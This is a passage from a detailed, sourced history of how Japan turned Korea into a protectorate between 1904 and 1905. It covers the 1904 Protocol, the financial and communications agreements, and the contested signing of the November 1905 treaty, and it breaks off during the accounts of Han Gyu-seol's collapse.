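# Japan's Protectorate over Korea (1905) and Its Annexation (1910)

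## Korea and Japan before 1904, and what a protectorate was

Japan held Korea as a protectorate from November 1905 until it annexed the country in August 1910. The treaty that established the protectorate gave the Foreign Office in Tokyo control of Korea's foreign relations. Over the next five years Japan gradually took over the rest of the Korean government, and a final treaty ended the Korean state. Japan had taken the first steps toward the protectorate during its war with Russia in 1904–05, which the two countries fought for control of Korea and Manchuria.

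Japan opened Korea to trade in 1876, drove out Chinese influence in 1895 and Russian influence in 1905, and annexed the country in 1910. Babicz sets out this sequence in *Race, Civilization, and National Security* but doubts that the path to annexation was so straight. He writes that in 1876 very few Japanese could imagine that their country would one day absorb Korea.

### Who governed in Seoul and Tokyo

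The kingdom of Joseon became the Korean Empire in October 1897, when its king, Gojong, took the title of emperor. A 1909 estimate put its population at almost thirteen million. Gojong had come to the throne as a boy in 1864 and spent much of his reign seeking one foreign power's help to hold off another. No elected assembly limited him. He ruled through ministers he appointed and dismissed, sometimes at the urging of a foreign legation. The ministers had foreign leanings of their own. Min Yeong-hwan, a relative of the queen, went to Russia in 1896 to ask for help. Yi Yong-ik, who managed the palace's money, was behind the 1904 declaration of neutrality. Yi Wan-yong, foreign minister in 1896, was prime minister by 1907 and negotiated the annexation in 1910.

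Historians have judged Gojong very differently. The American diplomatic historian Tyler Dennett held that Korea's own emperor had betrayed it. Kim Ki-Seok (2006), in *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905*, replies that American diplomatic records, and imperial letters that came to light in 1993, reveal a ruler who worked steadily through diplomacy to keep his sovereignty. (Gwangmu was the name of Gojong's reign as emperor.)

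In Tokyo, a cabinet conducted policy in the name of the Meiji emperor. Katsura Tarō, a general, was prime minister in both November 1905 and August 1910, with Komura Jutarō, a former minister to Korea, as his foreign minister. The constitution did not mention the genrō, a handful of elder statesmen, but no cabinet took a large step abroad without them. The army's chief of staff advised the emperor on operations without going through the prime minister. The army also had a patron among the genrō, Yamagata Aritomo, who had built Japan's modern forces.

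Itō Hirobumi, Japan's first prime minister and the main author of its constitution, is the most important genrō in this history. He had dealt with Korea for two decades before he went to govern it. According to the chronology in *Register of the Japan, Koshikan (Korea) records* (Nahm, 1999), compiled for the archive of Japan's legation in Seoul, he signed an agreement with China about Korea in 1885, negotiated over Korea with the Russian foreign minister in 1901, and arrived in Seoul as special envoy in March 1904 and again in November 1905. In December 1905 he became the first Resident-General, Japan's representative in Seoul under the protectorate.

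### The 1876 treaty and the war with China

Japan's modern relations with Korea began with a Western-style treaty. In 1875 a Japanese warship exchanged fire with Korean forts at Ganghwa, the island that guards the river approach to Seoul, and two Japanese commissioners concluded the treaty there the following February. Under the *Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, Korea agreed to open two ports besides Busan, where the Japanese already traded, and to let Japanese mariners survey its coasts. Japanese authorities would try any Japanese who committed an offence against a Korean in an open port, but Koreans in Japan received no matching privilege. Western powers had imposed much the same terms on Japan about twenty years earlier. Grishina, in *Reevaluating the Circumstances Surrounding the Conclusion of the 1876 Ganghwa Treaty*, notes that Korean historians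 have traditionally stressed that Korea signed against its will.

Under Article 1, Korea was an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. Korea's kings had long sent tribute to the Chinese emperor, and according to *Trope of a Sovereign State*, a study of Korea's early treaties, Japan wanted to pull Korea out of the order centred on China by recognising its independence under international law. The Korean court may have understood the clause differently. Chu (2011), in *Korean Perceptions of Japan during the Great Han Empire*, argues that Korea already considered itself independent and regarded the tribute as a matter between itself and China.

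Korea then signed treaties with the United States in 1882, Britain and Germany in 1883, Italy and Russia in 1884 and France in 1886, so by the 1890s Seoul had a small diplomatic corps. In the American treaty, each side promised its good offices if a third power wronged the other, and Gojong later put great weight on that promise.

Japanese governments cared about Korea chiefly for military reasons, as Babicz shows from the press and official papers. A Tokyo newspaper of 1880 compared an independent Korea to a Great Wall that Japan was building against Russia and China. In 1890 Yamagata, then prime minister, told the new parliament that a country must defend both its "line of sovereignty", meaning its own territory, and its "line of interest", the area from which foreign troops could threaten that territory. Korea lay at the centre of Japan's line of interest. Yamagata proposed that Japan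 and China jointly guarantee Korea's neutrality, on the model of Switzerland or Belgium, rather than that Japan take the country. Many Japanese writers also described Korea as a backward country that Japan had a duty, or at least a right, to civilise.

Japan and China had already come close to war in December 1884, when Korean reformers seized power for three days with the cooperation of the Japanese minister and Chinese troops put them down. In 1885 Itō and the Chinese statesman Li Hongzhang agreed that both countries would withdraw their troops from Korea and that each would notify the other before sending any back.

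In June 1894 the Korean court asked China for troops to help suppress the Tonghak rebellion, a peasant uprising. A day after the court first approached China, the Japanese cabinet decided to send a brigade if China sent troops. Korea demanded that the Japanese leave, and four foreign legations urged both armies to withdraw together, but the brigade stayed. According to Nahm's chronology, the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo instructed its minister in Seoul on 27 June to prepare a pretext for hostilities. Within a month, Gojong's father, a former regent, headed a new government under Japanese protection, and Japan was at war with China.

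The cabinets that followed, under Kim Hong-jip and others, passed a large programme of reforms while Japanese troops occupied the capital. They abolished slavery and the old civil service examinations and reorganised the ministries. Koreans had wanted some of these changes for years, so it is hard to separate the Korean reforms from the Japanese ones. In November 1894 the Japanese minister in Seoul, Inoue Kaoru, a veteran statesman who had negotiated the 1876 treaty, also presented Japan's own list, which became known as the Twenty Demands. A loan of three million yen from the Bank of Japan followed in March. Japan used loans and a friendly cabinet in Seoul again ten years later.

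### The murder of the queen and the rivalry with Russia

China lost the war and in April 1895 recognised Korea's complete independence. Russia, Germany and France then made Japan give back the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, which it had just won from China. This immediately weakened Japan's position in Seoul, where a group that looked to Russia for support brought down Kim Hong-jip's cabinet in May.

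On 8 October 1895 Japanese soldiers and civilians with swords entered the Gyeongbokgung palace and killed Gojong's wife, Queen Min, who opposed Japanese influence at court. *Assassination of Queen Min*, published by the Japanese government archive JACAR, attributes the attack to Miura Gorō, the Japanese minister. Miura met the other diplomats that afternoon and blamed disgruntled Korean soldiers. The Russian minister countered with the testimony of a European who had been in the palace. Horace Allen of the American legation reported that Miura had also forced the Korean foreign minister to write that the killers were Koreans in Japanese clothes. The Japanese government recalled Miura nine days after the murder and had him arrested.

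Historians still dispute how far up the responsibility went. Kim Young-Soo (2008), in *Two Perspectives on the 1895 Assassination of Queen Min*, reports that modern Japanese historians accept Miura's guilt but, relying on Japanese diplomatic papers and memoirs, hold that he acted without higher authority. Most Korean historians emphasize the role of the government in Tokyo. According to the Asia Business Daily, the historian Kim Mun-ja has since authenticated a letter indicating that a serving diplomat took a direct part. The letter strengthens the case against the legation but does not establish what the government in Tokyo knew.

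The murder left Gojong under the control of a cabinet he feared, and it did Japan more harm than good. That winter, irregular forces called "Righteous Armies" rose in the provinces to fight the Japanese and the reforms. In February 1896 Gojong and the crown prince secretly left the palace and took refuge in the Russian legation, where they stayed for a year. Kim Hong-jip was killed, and Yi Wan-yong became foreign minister in the new cabinet.

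Russia was a lukewarm protector. Its railway across Siberia was unfinished, its main interest was Manchuria, and it wanted no armed clash with Japan. Min Yeong-hwan asked in Russia for a loan and palace guards but got very little. During Min's visit, the Russian foreign minister also made an agreement with Yamagata about Korea. Japan made sure to tell Gojong about the agreement's secret provisions in March 1897. By then he had left the legation for another palace, and that October he proclaimed the empire.

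Russia pressed harder for a few months, sending a financial adviser and military instructors. The Independence Club, a reform society in Seoul whose members included Yi Wan-yong, campaigned against both, and Russia withdrew them in March 1898. In April Russia and Japan agreed not to interfere in Korea's internal affairs, and Russia acknowledged Japan's economic position there. Chu thinks the club misjudged its enemy, because it helped remove the only power that could keep Japan in check. His own evidence slightly weakens this argument, since Russia had already refused the Koreans most of what they asked for, and it gave way in 1898 partly because it preferred Manchuria to Korea.

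The bargain broke down after Russian troops occupied Manchuria in 1900. Russia proposed to neutralise Korea, much as Yamagata had wanted ten years before, but Japan now declined to discuss it until the Russians left Manchuria. Itō travelled to St Petersburg in late 1901 to seek recognition of Korea as a Japanese sphere of influence, and the talks failed in December. A month later Britain and Japan signed an alliance that recognised both Korea's independence and Japan's special interests there. In April 1903 Russian soldiers occupied Yongampo, a Korean harbour at the mouth of the Yalu river, and by autumn Japan and Russia were negotiating again, with war in prospect.

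Gojong responded by declaring Korea neutral in January 1904. According to Kim Ki-Seok, a French teacher and a Belgian adviser drafted the text from Yi Yong-ik's proposal. An emissary carried it to Chefoo in China, where the French consul, who also served as Korea's honorary consul, passed it to the powers. Between 21 and 29 January the consuls of Britain, Germany, France and Italy sent supportive replies.

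None of the replies made a commitment. Britain had wanted Korea to open Yongampo to foreign trade as a check on the Russians, and the Korean-language study *실현되지 않은 기대* ("Unfulfilled Expectations") finds that Korea's delay led the British to suspect its neutrality as well. Nahm records that the attempt to open the port failed because Russia objected, so the suspicion may have been unfair, but it still mattered. Japan ignored the declaration, its troops entered Seoul on 9 February, and Britain cooperated with Japan.

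### What lawyers meant by a protectorate

Lassa Oppenheim defined a protectorate in *International Law. A Treatise*, a standard textbook of the period. It arises when a weak state, by treaty, places itself under the protection of a strong one and hands over the management of all its more important international affairs. The protected state is then only "half-sovereign", under a kind of international guardianship. Oppenheim conceded that the term lacked legal precision. Jurists sorted protectorates into several classes, and the protecting state's powers depended on the wording of each treaty. Other governments also had to recognise the arrangement before the protector could represent the weaker state abroad.

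A protected state still existed in law. It kept its ruler and government, and the protector's treaties and wars were not automatically its own. During the Crimean War, English courts accepted that the Ionian Islands, then a British protectorate, were not necessarily at war with Russia just because Britain was. A colony had no such standing because it was a possession of the state that ruled it. Annexation ended the protected state's existence and made its territory a possession of the annexing power.

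In practice, the gap between a protectorate and annexation could be narrow. Oppenheim used Korea as an example of how much "foreign affairs" might include. In 1906 Russia appointed a consul-general to Korea and, after some hesitation, agreed that Japan, not Korea, should give him formal permission to act. In Tunisia, a French protectorate since 1881, the local ruler kept his throne under an arrangement that The Spectator (1914) called tantamount to annexation. Itō took Egypt as a model for Korea. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882, although it legally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, and did not declare a protectorate there until 1914.

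Oppenheim thought that protectorates over non-Christian states outside Europe were "nothing else than the first step to annexation". If the protector later annexed the state, as France did Madagascar in 1896, third states that had recognised the protectorate could object only if a treaty gave them the right. His 1912 edition appeared after Japan had annexed Korea, but the two examples he named, Tunisia and Zanzibar, were still protectorates. On paper, however, the 1905 treaty was temporary. In the period translation printed as *New Protocol Between Japan and Corea*, it was to bind the two governments only until Korea's "power and prosperity" were firmly established.

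The National Diet Library's *Japan's Annexation of Korea* starts the series of agreements with the wartime protocol of February 1904, which let Japan station troops in Korea. The dates of the transfers that followed come from Nahm's chronology.

| Date | Function | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1904 | Groundwork for the transfers | February 1904 Protocol: Japan may occupy strategic places, and Korea must take its advice on administration |
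| August 1904 | Finance | Agreement on advisers to the Korean government |
| 1 April 1905 | Communications | Agreement giving Japan control of the communications system |
| 17 November 1905 | Foreign affairs | 1905 treaty: Korea becomes a protectorate |
| 1 February 1906 | The cabinet's business | The Residency-General, the Resident-General's office, opens in Seoul |
| 19–24 July 1907 | The throne and lawmaking | Gojong's abdication in favour of his son Sunjong, then the 1907 agreement |
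| 1 August 1907 | The army | Disbandment of all units except the palace guard |
| October 1907 to June 1910 | Police, courts and prisons | Police protocol (29 October 1907), memorandum on courts and prisons (12 July 1909), transfer of police power (24 June 1910) |
| 22 August 1910 | Sovereignty | Treaty of annexation |

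## Finance and communications: the wartime agreements of 1904 and 1905

On 30 December 1903, before the war with Russia began, Japan's cabinet resolved to bring Korea under Japanese power whatever happened, by force if need be, but to find a respectable legal ground if it could. The ministers thought that an alliance, or some other agreement to protect Korea, would be the most convenient ground. Katayama (2005), in *韓国保護国化過程におけるメディアの韓国認識*, a study of Japanese newspapers during the war, quotes the decision.

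Hayashi Gonsuke, Japan's minister in Seoul, spent January 1904 pressing Korean officials to sign a secret pact. According to Kubo's *Ito Hirobumi and Meiji Japan's Policy toward Korea* (2018), Yi Yong-ik persuaded Gojong to wait until Japan had answered Korea's declaration of neutrality, and the talks stalled on 25 January. Two weeks later, Japanese troops held the capital. Hayashi reopened the talks, and on 23 February the acting foreign minister, Yi Ji-yong, signed the agreement now known as the February 1904 Protocol.

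That same day the Japanese took Yi Yong-ik to the port of Incheon, to send him to Japan for what Hayashi called a tour. Hayashi had told Tokyo that Yi would be a serious obstacle to reforming the Korean government, and he proposed to send three other officials after him. His report went to the Meiji emperor, the prime minister and four of the genrō, so the legation was acting with Tokyo's knowledge.

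### The February 1904 Protocol

The Protocol has six articles, reproduced in English by "The World and Japan" Database. Article I required Korea to place full confidence in Japan and "adopt the advice of the latter in regard to improvements in administration". Japan promised to ensure the safety of Korea's imperial house in Article II, and "definitively" guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity in Article III.

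Under Article IV of the Protocol, if a third power's aggression or an internal disturbance endangered the imperial house or Korean territory, Japan was to take whatever measures the circumstances required, and Korea was to fully facilitate them. For this purpose, Japan could occupy any places it needed for strategic reasons. The article did not require Korea's consent to each occupation, and the Protocol had no expiry date, so the right could outlast the war.

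Under Article V, neither government could make an agreement with a third power that went against the Protocol's principles unless the other consented. Article VI left the details to Japan's representative and the Korean foreign minister. Katayama thinks Japan was leaving room here for further agreements, and officials in the same two posts did conclude the later ones.

Historians differ over which articles Japan cared about most. Katayama treats the first three as reassurance for the Koreans and finds Japan's real purpose in the rest. Kubo counts only Articles II and III as reassurance and argues that Article I revived the internal reforms Japan had tried to push through in 1894. The wording supports Kubo, since Korea promised to adopt Japan's advice and not merely to hear it. The newspaper *Jiji Shinpō* took the promise literally in August 1904, arguing that Korea had a duty to accept all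 of Japan's recommendations. The Residency-General later governed largely through advice of this kind.

The guarantee of independence was hard to reconcile with what Japan was telling everyone else. Kubo points out that Japan had spoken of Korea's "preservation" in its declaration of war less than two weeks earlier, dropping the word "independence", which it had used freely in 1894. She calls this speaking with two tongues.

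Itō went to Seoul in March to make sure that the court understood its position. Gojong and two of his sons had given 180,000 yen toward Japan's war costs, and Itō brought a larger gift in return. He told Gojong that Korea must carry out the Protocol and remove any obstacles to it. He also warned, through the minister of the household, that Japan would treat Korea as an enemy if Korean troops turned on the Japanese during a setback in the war. Gojong asked Itō to recommend a trusted Japanese to advise him at court. Kubo takes this as a sign that Gojong still had confidence in Itō, but it may equally have been courtesy from a ruler whose capital was under occupation.

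### The cabinet's policy of 31 May 1904

By May the Japanese army had crossed the Yalu into Manchuria, and the leaders in Tokyo began to discuss what to do with Korea after the war. Matsukata Masayoshi, a genrō and former finance minister, wrote a long letter to Itō urging Japan to act at once, while its army held Korea and the other powers were watching the fighting. He wanted Japan to direct Korea's diplomacy, making the Korean foreign ministry in effect a Japanese bureau. He also wanted Japan to supervise Korea's finances, put Japanese money into circulation there and take over the country's defence. Japan would have the powers of a protector, while Korea kept "the name of independence".

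The genrō approved a policy on 30 May and the cabinet adopted it the next day. According to Kubo, the ministers resolved to secure the real power of protection over Korea in political and military affairs and to expand Japan's economic interests there. They reasoned that the Protocol, in which Japan had "definitively" guaranteed Korean independence three months earlier, already gave Japan a measure of protection, but that Korea's government was too corrupt to keep the country independent for long. They concluded that Japan needed firmer agreements on defence, foreign relations and finance.

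An accompanying programme listed six fields of action:

- defence
- supervision of foreign affairs
- supervision of finance
- control of transport
- control of communications
- settlement and development of land

Japan had planned a protectorate in some detail eighteen months before the 1905 treaty, though Kubo does not think the ministers were yet considering annexation in any concrete way.

### Martial law

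Without waiting for further agreements, the Korea Garrison Army, formed in March 1904, seized land for bases and a railway and forced Koreans to work for it. Riots broke out around Seoul and farther south, and from about August they spread to the north. People also cut the telegraph lines the army depended on.

In July 1904 the garrison's commander, Haraguchi Kensai, posted military regulations along the main railways and telegraph lines, and in November the army extended them to the whole country. Each town and village was responsible for the safety of the lines within its boundaries. Anyone who damaged the lines or sheltered an offender could face death, and the army paid informers. Haraguchi said he generally favoured conciliation but had to punish deliberate sabotage very severely.

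Between July 1904 and October 1905, Japanese military tribunals sentenced 257 Koreans under these rules, and the army executed 35 of them. The Korean government protested that the trials were unfair and the penalties too harsh, and asked to have its own officials present. The Japanese replied that the government had no right to demand this.

Haraguchi issued the regulations without consulting the Korean government. Article IV of the Protocol allowed "necessary measures" against disturbances, but no article gave Japan the power to try Korean subjects. The garrison also took over the policing of Seoul in July 1904, and in January 1905 it forbade Korean police and soldiers to keep public order independently. In Hamgyeong, the north-eastern province where Russian and Japanese troops had fought, it set up a military government in October 1904 and claimed the right to appoint and dismiss Korean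 governors and magistrates. When Japanese police advisers joined the Korean force early in 1905, the army had already been exercising some of that force's powers for months.

### The wasteland scheme

Japan's first large demand after the May policy was for land, and it failed. On 6 June 1904 Hayashi presented the foreign minister, Yi Ha-yeong, with a scheme devised by Nagamori Tōkichirō, a former official of the Japanese finance ministry. Korea was to entrust Nagamori with reclaiming and managing all the uncultivated land in the country. The scheme exempted court and state land already under cultivation, and private land whose ownership was clear. Nagamori would pay nothing for each piece of land for the first five years after putting it to use.

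Much depended on which land counted as waste, and a Tokyo newspaper, the *Miyako Shimbun*, observed that uncultivated land was in practice very hard to tell from cultivated land. The Korea Review, an English-language monthly published in Seoul, favoured opening up new land and thought that Korean farming was in decline. But its article *Japanese Industrial Projects in Korea* (1904) pointed out that the unused land mostly lay higher up the valleys than the rice fields, so whoever farmed it could divert the water from the fields below. The article predicted that Korean farmers would fight to the death over this. It also asked why land that was free of rent should be free of tax as well, when the Korean government drew almost all its revenue from the land tax.

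Yi Ha-yeong refused the demand at the end of June, saying that Korea would reclaim its own land. The Japanese chargé d'affaires warned him that a refusal would damage relations between the two countries. In July the Korean government answered that all land in Korea belonged either to the state or to the people, and that it had none to give to foreigners. Whenever the legation resubmitted the application, the foreign ministry returned it.

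The public campaign was the largest Seoul had seen since the Japanese landed. The *Hwangseong Sinmun*, a Korean daily, attacked the scheme from 20 June, and at least a dozen people sent memorials against it to the throne. On 13 July opponents founded the Boanhoe, or Society for the Promotion of Peace and Safety, which held mass meetings in the commercial centre of the city. Former ministers joined it, and letters went out to every district asking country people to come to Seoul. One former foreign minister set up a Korean company to develop the land instead. Gojong gave money to the *Hwangseong Sinmun* and ordered it not to stop publication again.

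Japan's response turned the land dispute into a dispute over who policed the capital. Japanese police arrested Song Su-man, a leader of the society, as he addressed a meeting, while Japanese civilians with drawn revolvers held back the crowd. A few days later gendarmes seized the society's papers and more of its leaders, and charged at a crowd with their swords. Hayashi offered to withdraw the demand if the society disbanded first, but its members suspected a trick and refused. Hayashi told the editors of the two Korean dailies to submit each issue to the Japanese for approval the night before. On 27 July additional troops, reportedly 6,000, began to enter the city.

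Despite the arrests, Komura, the foreign minister in Tokyo, instructed Hayashi on 29 September to shelve the scheme. Katayama shows that the scheme also had little support in the Japanese press. Of the newspapers he examined, only the *Kokumin Shimbun*, which was close to the government, and the *Tokyo Asahi Shimbun* wanted it carried out at once. Several others thought it premature or objected to Nagamori himself, whom one paper compared to a gambler. A small socialist weekly called the scheme plunder. The Korea Review gave some credit to foreigners in Seoul, who had spoken out against it.

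Korean resistance was still the decisive cause, because without it the legation would have obtained the signature in June and the Japanese newspapers would have had much less to argue about. The Korean government was also in an unusually strong position, because the court, the ministries and the crowds in the street all wanted the same thing, and Japan needed a Korean signature for a grant of land. But few of the Japanese critics objected to control of Korea itself. *Jiji Shinpō* thought that the government had taken the steps in the wrong order and should have installed advisers first.

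### The advisers and the currency

On 4 August Komura told Hayashi to have Korea engage a financial adviser and a diplomatic adviser, and Japan and Korea concluded an agreement on 22 August. The text in "The World and Japan" Database carries the name of Yun Chi-ho, the acting foreign minister, but Kubo names Yi Ha-yeong and the finance minister, Pak Jeong-yang, as the Korean signatories.

The agreement had three clauses. Korea would engage a Japanese financial adviser on Japan's recommendation, and "all matters concerning finance shall be dealt with after his counsel being taken". It would also engage a foreigner recommended by Japan to advise the foreign ministry on all important matters. Finally, it would consult Japan before making treaties or granting concessions to foreigners. Japan thus gained a say over concessions to others, although it was about to give up the wasteland scheme.

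A Korean finance minister who took the adviser's counsel was, in practice, asking for Japan's approval. The phrase about counsel itself required him only to ask for an opinion, but he could not put through a budget, a tax or a loan without asking, and Korea had already promised in the February 1904 Protocol to adopt Japan's advice on administration. The adviser, Megata Tanetarō, was also a Japanese official, the head of the finance ministry's tax bureau. On 8 January 1905 Hayashi wired Megata's plan for the Korean currency to Komura, in a telegram in the Foreign Ministry file *1.General / Part 2*. Megata ended his outline by saying that he awaited instructions. In August, according to *1.General / Part 5* of the same file, he was still signing reports on Korean coinage as head of the tax bureau.

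Korea's money badly needed reform. The traditional coin, which foreigners called cash, had a square hole in the middle, and people carried it on strings of a thousand. In 1891, a Mexican silver dollar was worth 650 of these coins in Seoul, so even small purchases could mean hiring men and ponies to carry the money (Neff, 2018, *Cash and carry in Joseon*). Nickel coins also circulated, but many were of poor quality.

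Megata proposed enforcing a currency law that Korea had passed in 1901 but had not carried out. Any coin that matched the law's standards of weight, fineness, denomination and shape would count as Korean money. Japanese coins would meet those standards and so circulate in Korea, as Matsukata had recommended. The Dai-ichi Bank, a private Japanese bank with branches in Korea, would lend the money for the change, and Korea would pledge its customs revenue as security.

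The next stage was to exchange the nickel coins and drive the defective ones out of use. The officials whom Tokyo sent to discuss the reform with Megata reported in *1.General / Part 3* that he urged great secrecy on them. But word got out, and a telegram of 3 August 1905 in *1.General / Part 4* describes alarmed merchants in Seoul spending their nickel coins on land, houses, cotton cloth and other goods before the government could reject the coins.

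Under the currency reform, people holding sound coin could exchange it, but those holding defective coin stood to lose money, even if they had accepted it in good faith. Merchants who spent their coin on property in time passed the risk to the sellers. People who heard late, or who had too little money to buy a house or a stock of cloth, could not do this. A sounder currency would eventually make trade easier for Koreans as well as Japanese, but the people who lost money had no part in deciding how to carry out the reform.

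After the reform, Korea's government depended on a foreign bank, Japan's Dai-ichi Bank, for much of the work of a central bank. The Foreign Ministry's file on Korean finance, in *Part 2*, covers contracts under which the bank handled the Korean treasury's funds and took up Korean public bonds. The bank also issued notes for use in Korea. The collectors' catalogue Numisquare describes a five-yen note of 1906 that the bank promised to exchange for Japanese currency at any of its Korean branches.

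The diplomatic adviser was Durham White Stevens, an American who had been working for the Japanese legation in Washington. *Jiji Shinpō* did not understand why Japan had agreed to appoint a foreigner and worried that Japan would have to rewrite the clause if it later wanted a Japanese adviser. Part of the reason may be that, according to Kubo, some Korean officials objected to discussing foreign affairs with a Japanese adviser. An American may also have looked less alarming to the other legations. Korea still had its own foreign minister and its own diplomats abroad, but it could no longer handle important business without consulting both Stevens and the Japanese government. In March 1908 Korean emigrants in San Francisco attacked Stevens after he had defended Japanese rule in the press, and he died of his wounds.

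### Posts, telegraphs and coastal shipping

The advisers left the Korean ministries nominally in charge, but Japan took direct control of the communications service. It already controlled the telegraph wires, which was why Gojong had sent out his declaration of neutrality through China. On 1 April 1905 Hayashi and Yi Ha-yeong, the minister who had refused the wasteland scheme, signed an agreement that gave Japan the rest of the communications service.

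Under the *Agreement between Japan and Corea, signed April 1, 1905, regarding Communications Services*, Korea transferred control of its posts, telegraphs and telephones, except the imperial household's telephones, to the Japanese government. Japan also received the use of the land, buildings and equipment, which the two governments were to inventory. To extend the network, Japan could take state land without payment and private land with compensation, and it could import materials duty-free. In return, Japan would pay for the extension, employ as many Koreans as possible and give Korea a suitable share of any profit. Korea could keep its own communications board as long as the board did not interfere.

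The two governments cited Korea's administration and finances as the reason for the merger. Japan's army, then at war, also had an obvious interest in the lines, and the Japanese cabinet had listed control of communications among its aims in May 1904.

Under Article VII of the communications agreement, Japan would exercise Korea's rights and carry out its duties under existing postal and telegraph agreements with other countries, and would conclude any new ones on Korea's behalf. In this one field, Japan was already conducting Korea's foreign relations more than seven months before the 1905 treaty. Under Article X, the two governments might agree to return the services to Korea once its finances showed "an ample surplus". But Japan's adviser now supervised those finances, and even a surplus would not have obliged Japan to return anything.

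In August 1905, a further agreement opened Korea's coastal and inland waters to Japanese vessels. Hayashi had advised in March 1904 that Japan should gradually acquire rights over railways, coastal and river traffic, and fisheries, to avoid attracting attention. Japan took a different approach to Korea's foreign relations, which the cabinet resolved on 8 April 1905, a week after the communications agreement, to bring under Japanese control through a treaty of protection. It would wait only until it could obtain the treaty with as little objection as possible from the other powers.

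## Foreign affairs: how the treaty of November 1905 was signed

Japan waited until the war was over. Russia accepted Japan's predominance in Korea in the peace treaty of 5 September 1905, and by then Britain and the United States had given their consent too. On 27 October the cabinet in Tokyo resolved to put the protectorate into effect. Kubo does not say whether Japan planned to declare it unilaterally if Korea refused. The cabinet preferred a signed treaty and sent Itō to get one. Officially, he was going to Seoul to pay the Meiji emperor's respects to the Korean imperial house. He arrived on 9 November.

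### The cabinet in Seoul

Japan had already influenced the choice of the ministers who would have to agree to the treaty. In early September Gojong wanted Min Yeong-hwan, who had gone to Russia for help in 1896, as his foreign minister. Hayashi, Japan's minister in Seoul, rejected Min and two other nominees, according to Fujimura Michio (1972) in *韓国侍従武官からみた日本の韓国併合*, an annotated edition of the memoirs of Gojong's aide-de-camp Eo Dam. On 18 September a cabinet took office under Han Gyu-seol, with Pak Je-sun as foreign minister. A week later Min warned Gojong in a secret memorial that Japan was filling the ministries with its own flatterers, including Yi Geun-taek and Yi Ji-yong.

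The ministers were not simply for or against Japan. That same month the finance minister, Min Yeong-gi, was passing palace secrets to the Japanese legation, but in November he opposed the treaty.

Min Yeong-hwan had also quarrelled with Gojong over who should decide foreign questions. According to Eo Dam, Min argued that the emperor put himself in danger by negotiating alone, and that the ministers should settle such matters in council and take responsibility for the result. Gojong took this as an insult. Eo dictated his memoirs in 1930, when he was a general in the Japanese army. Fujimura finds them mostly accurate but warns of factual mistakes and gossip. If Eo's account is true, Gojong left the decision to his ministers in November after refusing to do roughly the same in September.

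### 15 and 16 November

Gojong put off a private meeting with Itō by pleading illness, but received him on the afternoon of 15 November. Itō told him that Japan would have to conduct Korea's diplomacy for the sake of lasting peace in East Asia and the safety of the Korean throne. Gojong said he would accept any arrangement on the substance if Korea could keep the outward form of its own diplomacy, and he repeated this request several times. Itō replied that diplomacy could not be divided into form and substance, and that Japan's draft was final. Gojong agreed to have his foreign minister consider it.

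The next morning Hayashi formally presented the draft to Pak and explained it article by article. In the afternoon Itō invited the ministers and several elder statesmen to his lodgings. According to the Japanese record that Kubo follows, Han conceded that Korea's independence had always rested on Japanese support but begged to keep at least the form of independence. He compared Korea to a dying patient kept alive only by its foreign relations. Gwon Jung-hyeon, the minister of agriculture, commerce and industry, said that the treaty would leave Korea worse off than it had been as a tributary of China. Yi Wan-yong, now education minister, and Yi Ha-yeong, now justice minister, accepted Itō's explanation.

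### The night of 17 November

The Japanese record is the fullest source for the next day, but Japanese officials wrote it and had strong reason to show that Korea had agreed. *Some Differing Approaches* (2005), a post on the history blog Frog in Well, presents it alongside several other versions, quoted from the main English-language histories. The two that differ most are Peter Duus's *The Abacus and the Sword* and Young Ick Lew's chapters in *Korea Old and New*.

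In Duus's account, Hayashi invited the whole cabinet to lunch at the Japanese legation. He had asked General Hasegawa Yoshimichi, commander of the Korea Garrison Army, to line the route with troops as a "protective guard" and to post more around the palace. Hasegawa had plenty of men because he was under orders to keep a large force in Seoul at all times. In April, Japan had made Korea cut its own army by about half.

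The ministers could not agree over lunch and wanted the emperor to decide. At about three o'clock they left for the palace with Hayashi and heard that Gojong was ill. According to Kubo, the ministers did confer in the emperor's presence that day. They gave the Japanese a contradictory account of the result, saying that Gojong had ordered them to reach an amicable compromise and that the meeting had decided to reject the treaty.

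Itō came to the palace with Hasegawa at eight in the evening. Gojong declined to see him, again because of illness, and left the matter to the ministers. Itō then asked them one by one whether they were for or against the treaty. The answers in the table come from Kubo's account, which does not include one from Yi Ji-yong, the interior minister. Duus counts him in favour.

| Minister | Office | Answer | Itō's count | One of the "five traitors" |
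|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han Gyu-seol | Prime minister | Opposed, and would resign | Against | No |
| Min Yeong-gi | Finance | Opposed | Against | No |
| Pak Je-sun | Foreign affairs | Opposed, unless ordered to agree | For | Yes |
| Yi Wan-yong | Education | Agreed without conditions | For | Yes |
| Yi Ha-yeong | Justice | Thought the treaty unnecessary, then gave way | For | No |
| Yi Geun-taek | Army | Had been in favour, but would follow Han | For | Yes |
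| Gwon Jung-hyeon | Agriculture, commerce and industry | Agreed, but wanted changes | For | Yes |
| Yi Ji-yong | Interior | Not given | Not given | Yes |

Itō reached a majority by counting some very doubtful answers as consent. Pak said he flatly refused to make such an agreement through diplomatic negotiation, but could not help it if he received an order. Itō took this to mean that Pak would sign if the emperor told him to, and counted him in favour. Pak said nothing more. Yi Ha-yeong argued that Korea needed no new treaty because the agreement of August 1904 already required it to consult Japan on foreign affairs. Itō reminded him that he had spoken differently the day before, and Yi conceded that Korea had repeatedly broken that agreement.

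Yi Geun-taek's answer was the strangest of those counted as a yes. He had supported Yi Wan-yong earlier in the day but now said that ministers shared responsibility, so he would defer to the prime minister. The prime minister opposed the treaty, so Yi Geun-taek's answer should have counted as a no. Of the seven ministers whose answers Kubo gives, only Yi Wan-yong agreed without reservation.

The Koreans then obtained a few changes of wording. According to Kubo, Itō left the palace at 12:20 a.m., and Hayashi and Pak concluded the treaty at 1:00 a.m. on 18 November, although it is dated the 17th. The Korean government had received the formal draft less than two days before.

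### Han Gyu-seol and the seal

The accounts disagree most sharply about the prime minister, Han. In Kubo's version, Han said he had to resign because he had gone against his emperor and differed from his colleagues, and he left the room in tears. Duus writes that Han walked unsteadily toward the emperor's rooms, apparently to stop Gojong from consenting, but entered the women's quarters by mistake and fainted. When Hayashi heard what the screaming was about, he told someone to throw water on Han's face, and the discussion went on without Han. Lew writes that Japanese gendarmes dragged Han from the chamber.

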